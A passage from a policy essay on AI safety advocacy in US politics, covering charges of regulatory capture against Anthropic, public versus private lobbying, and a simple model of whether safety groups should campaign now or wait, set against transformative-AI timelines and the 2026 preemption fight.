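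A later reviewer accepted the essay's facts but gave it a score of zero. The reviewer argued that Americans' social identities now line up so closely with their parties that any prominent issue will become partisan unless the country changes its voting system. If so, informing the public would help make AI a partisan issue, a drawback Ngo did not account for. In the 2025 Pew survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI, so the prediction had not yet come true.

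### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature" in a published essay. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*, he asked AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, then at the White House, replied that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses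 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker had just said that, according to people he trusted, Dario Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answered in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive while its largest companies use the rules to keep newcomers out.

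It is hard to tell from the laws a company supports whether its concern is sincere or self-interested, because even a selfish team in the racing model gains from a minimum standard that binds everyone. Amodei's warnings from before Anthropic existed are better evidence of sincerity. Campaigners with nothing to sell want stricter rules than the companies do, so fear of AI cannot just be a sales technique.

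Another clue is who pays for the rules. Suppose compliance costs every company $2 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million, but 0.004% for a company that earns $50 billion. A large company that wanted protection from start-ups would therefore try to make the law cover everyone. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, where the same cost would be 0.4%, so the law gives Anthropic very little protection from small competitors.

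Anthropic and OpenAI had a large say in some of the state laws. They may have used it to get weak rules, which is more plausible than Sacks's charge that they sought burdensome ones. This should worry safety groups more than his charge does, especially groups that receive a developer's money. Such a group would be more credible if it could name an important issue on which it had publicly opposed its donor.

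### Persuading voters or going round them

How much justification a group's influence needs depends partly on whether the public can see what the group wants and reverse what it achieves.

| Method | Can the public see the aim? | Can the public reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the first superintelligence | Only if the builder reveals it | Probably not |
| Private advice to officials | Seldom | Yes, if people find out |
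| Election ads about other subjects | Not from the ads | At a later election |
| Open lobbying for a bill | Yes | Yes, by electing people who will repeal it |
| A local ballot measure | Yes | Yes, by another vote |

The evidence gives little support to one excuse for bypassing voters, which is that they cannot follow the argument or will just believe whatever their party tells them. In 2003, Hibbard called a similar attitude contempt for the public. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues and told some participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, held the opposite view. The leader's view often influenced people more than the message did, but the message was just as persuasive to people who knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey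 and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently checked the analysis and confirmed the result.

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues found in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* that Danish politicians relied heavily on their existing attitudes when they interpreted new data, and that giving them more information strengthened this tendency. A safety group that briefs legislators in private therefore cannot assume that they will be more rational than the audience at a public meeting.

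Raemon gives a better reason for some secrecy. Rivals can sabotage a campaign if they hear of it too early, so he would let watchdogs work privately at first. Publishing everything later answers part of the objection, but large donors still have much more influence than other citizens.

Safety groups can fairly reply that nobody elected the AI companies either, and that these companies are exposing everyone to a risk without asking. This is a good reason to demand that the public get a say, but it does not entitle the groups to decide for it. Experts know more than most voters about how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority over how much risk a society should accept in return for cures or wealth.

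This is hardest to accept for people who expect extinction. If voters heard the whole argument and still chose to develop AI quickly, a group committed to persuasion could only keep arguing, and it might not get another election.

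## Acting early or waiting

Someone can accept that safety groups have every right to campaign and still want them to wait until they know more or the public is more worried. Meanwhile, the groups could do research, recruit people and quietly advise officials. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much the delay would improve a later campaign and how likely transformative AI is to arrive first.

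### Reasons to start early

Political work takes a long time to produce results. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that a majoritarian strategy needed decades. Jason Green-Lowe was more optimistic in May 2025 but still expected Congress to take at least six to nine months to pass a bill with passionate support from both parties. An agency would then have to hire staff, write rules and give companies time to comply, so a bill introduced that month would start to change companies' behaviour around October 2027. No bill had that kind of support, and he thought a movement might need three years to build it, which would push the date to 2030.

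Even New York's RAISE Act, which mostly requires disclosure, takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it.

Bullock argues that the federal government should start building the expertise for complex regulation well before it needs to intervene, because it cannot do so in days or even months. He thinks a federal law could be useful even if the Commerce Department used it badly at first, because the legal powers would be ready when a later scare made officials want them.

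Campaigners need practice too. In March 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong discussed running a presidential candidate on AI safety in 2028, and argued that the movement should gain experience in politics before it faces a major contest it has to win. Party strategists know who their base is, which voters might switch, which messages work and how their campaigns usually fail. The writer thought safety campaigners knew few of these things about their own cause and could learn them only by campaigning, perhaps in the 2026 midterms.

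The movement has chosen better candidates as it has gained experience. In 2022 donors backed Carrick Flynn, who had never held office, and in 2026 they backed three candidates who had written state AI laws, two of whom won. Experience is only part of the explanation, since nobody had a record of writing such laws in 2022.

Leicht similarly argues that new groups meet suspicion if they spend heavily in Washington without a track record, so they need time to recruit trusted senior people and test their messages. A donor who waits until the 2028 primaries may find no suitable group to fund.

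Campaigners can practise where less is at stake. Green-Lowe suggests state or local politics for people who don't feel ready for Congress. Doug Fiefia's AI bill died in the Utah Senate in 2026, and according to Keith, he plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, when he will be a state senator.

### Reasons to wait

A campaign that starts early may ask for the wrong rules. The limit Hibbard proposed in 2003 would now cover a single AI chip. Even in 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, saw no consensus on whether speeding up AI was good or bad. Two years later he tentatively supported several policies, so he had learned something by waiting.

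Green-Lowe answers that this stage is over. He thinks researchers already know enough to say that a company should have to check with an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. In his view, more research would not much raise the odds of passing such a rule, because the obstacle is developers' incentives rather than a shortage of ideas. He also expects AI to change faster every year, so waiting for the technology to settle would mean never legislating. His bill would have created an office to keep its technical thresholds up to date.

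This argument is convincing for a general duty to get a second opinion, but less so for the details of that duty, since SB 1047's first central requirement failed partly because nobody knew how to meet it.

An early law may also be hard to amend, although Colorado replaced its 2024 law within two years. The replacement was weaker, so the bigger danger may be that opponents get a second chance once a law's supporters have moved on. A federal law that overrides state laws is more serious, because the states could not fill its gaps while Congress was busy with something else. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws.

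The law professor Peter Salib thinks people raise such worries too readily. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) criticised writers who wanted rules on catastrophic risk but opposed both SB 1047 and RAISE for vague terms, badly sized fines and poorly funded enforcement. He pointed out that nearly every law has these faults. He thought critics should reject an imperfect bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to believe that legislators would offer it, because otherwise the likely alternatives were a worse law or none.

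People also fear that early political fights will prompt opponents to organise. Green-Lowe replies that the opposition already exists. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Most of them worked on other subjects, but at least one would have noticed a safety bill during the months it takes to pass. He adds that staying silent also has a downside, because the public would ask why people who feared a disaster had never proposed a law.

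Failed attempts can still make the next one harder, and the best example comes from the other side, the AI industry. When its allies in Congress made their second attempt of 2025 to override state AI laws, the coalition that had opposed the first was still together, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. The coalition remained in place in 2026.

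### A two-period model

A simple model shows how these reasons trade off. Suppose that a movement wants one good law and can try for it now, later, or both:

- An attempt now succeeds with chance a.
- An attempt later succeeds with chance b, or b − c if an earlier attempt has failed.
- Transformative AI arrives between the two attempts with chance p, and then it is too late.

A movement that waits gets its law with chance (1 − p)b. A movement that acts now succeeds at once with chance a. If it fails, it can try again provided that transformative AI has not arrived, so its total chance is a + (1 − a)(1 − p)(b − c). Acting early is better when

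a + (1 − a)(1 − p)(b − c) > (1 − p)b.

If a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a later attempt is three times as likely to succeed as an early one, and an early failure cuts the later chance by a third. With no risk of running out of time (p = 0), the chance of success is 0.30 for waiting and 0.28 for acting early. The two chances are equal at p = 1/6, or about 17%. At p = 0.5, the chance is 0.15 for waiting and 0.19 for acting early.

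The case for waiting depends heavily on c. If a failed attempt did no harm, acting early would never be worse, because it would add an extra try. With these numbers and no time pressure, waiting is better only if a failure lowers the later chance of success by more than about 8 percentage points.

What organisers learn from a failed campaign offsets some of the damage. If it adds 5 points to their later chance of success, the net damage is only 5 points, and acting early is better at every value of p.

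The risk that an early law will be weak is a reason to wait. Suppose the law a movement can win now is worth half as much as a good one, and passing it rules out a better one later. Acting early is then better only if p is above 58%. If legislators had a 30% chance of upgrading the weak law later, the threshold would fall only to 52%. However, a weak law is usually easier to pass. If asking for half as much tripled the chance of early success to 30%, acting early would be better whenever p was above about 6%.

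| Strategy | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | Better than waiting when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 | |
| Act early | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 | p is above 17% |
| Act early and learn from failure | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 | Always |
| Act early, but the law is worth half | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.14 | p is above 58% |
| Ask early for an easier law worth half | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.22 | p is above 6% |

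These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model also leaves out several things that matter:

- It treats a law as effective the day it passes. On Green-Lowe's timetable, a law that passes a year before transformative AI might bind nobody in time.
- It assumes that b does not depend on what the movement does in the meantime. A group that spends the wait recruiting and testing messages will do better than one that spends it writing papers.
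- It ignores the growing power of the companies. Green-Lowe fears that a government whose armed forces depend on AI companies will find it hard to regulate them, in which case b falls with time.
- A serious accident could raise b overnight, and would help most a movement that already had a bill ready.
- A law that slowed development would itself lower p.

A movement can also act early in one place and wait in another, for instance by passing state laws while it holds out for a better federal law.

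### When transformative AI might arrive

The break-even points above are useful only with an estimate of p, and informed people disagree widely about it. Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario is an intelligence explosion in 2027, while Zvi Mowshowitz also allows for a fairly normal 2029. The LessWrong writer who wanted practice before 2028 assumed that transformative AI would arrive before 2033. Bullock wrote in July 2026 that AI might have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Green-Lowe did not claim to know whether superintelligence would come in 2027, 2037 or 2047.

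Part of this disagreement is about which event to forecast. An intelligence explosion inside one company might come some time before AI transforms the economy, and AI could endanger national security without being superintelligent. Campaigners should probably forecast the earliest event after which governments could no longer regulate the companies effectively.

Green-Lowe's three dates show how much the disagreement matters. Suppose that for each date, someone sees a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of that year, and that the yearly chance of its arrival stays constant from the end of 2026.

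| Even odds by the end of | Chance of arrival within two years | Chance of arrival within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 75% | 94% |
| 2037 | 12% | 22% |
| 2047 | 6% | 12% |

With the basic numbers in the model, somebody who expects transformative AI around 2037 should be willing to wait two years for a better chance, which is roughly when the next president takes office, but not four. Somebody who expects it around 2047 could wait four years. For somebody who expects it in 2027, waiting makes sense only if an early attempt is almost hopeless or would do a lot of damage.

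Two people can agree about how politics works and still disagree about when to start campaigning if they expect transformative AI at different times. Campaigners who expect it soon also have a reason to accept weaker laws, since they cannot count on another chance to pass stronger ones.

### The bet against a federal deal

The groups that opposed the Great American AI Act in June 2026 made this kind of bet. Leicht thinks they expected state laws and growing public attention to keep improving the deal on offer. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories accepted that the draft had some worthwhile provisions but wrote that Congress could pass those on their own "whenever it likes". They asked for minimum federal standards that states could exceed.

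This was risky by Salib's test. The groups could describe a better law, but in June they had little evidence that Congress would offer it. Congress could have passed safety rules for years and had not. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms.

The terms on offer have since moved closer to what the groups wanted. Lori Trahan's outline of 19 November contains the floor they asked for. House Democrats elected Ted Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill with a floor. The groups also seem to have given up little by refusing in June, since Leicht, who liked the draft, thought it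 would never pass.

The Democrats would need Republican votes to pass a better bill. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* describes this obstacle as welcome, on the grounds that the threat of a veto will stop heavy-handed regulation. The bet may therefore have led to a much better bill that cannot become law before 2029.

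Rising public concern may also help other causes more than frontier safety. Anger over data centres helped the Democrats win, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but there has been no such vote on frontier safety.

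Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that people who take transformative AI seriously, whether they want to speed it up or make it safe, could soon lose influence within their own coalitions and should strike a deal while they still have some. If he is right, waiting may make the law that safety groups want less likely, even though it raises the chance of some AI law.

Campaigners can get laws passed in the states while Congress is stuck, because Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more states. Those laws would also strengthen the campaigners' position in any later federal negotiation. But a state cannot negotiate with China, and none has the federal government's expertise. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 therefore has good reason to prefer a modest federal bill that President Trump would sign to a strong one that he would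 veto, provided the modest bill leaves state laws in place.
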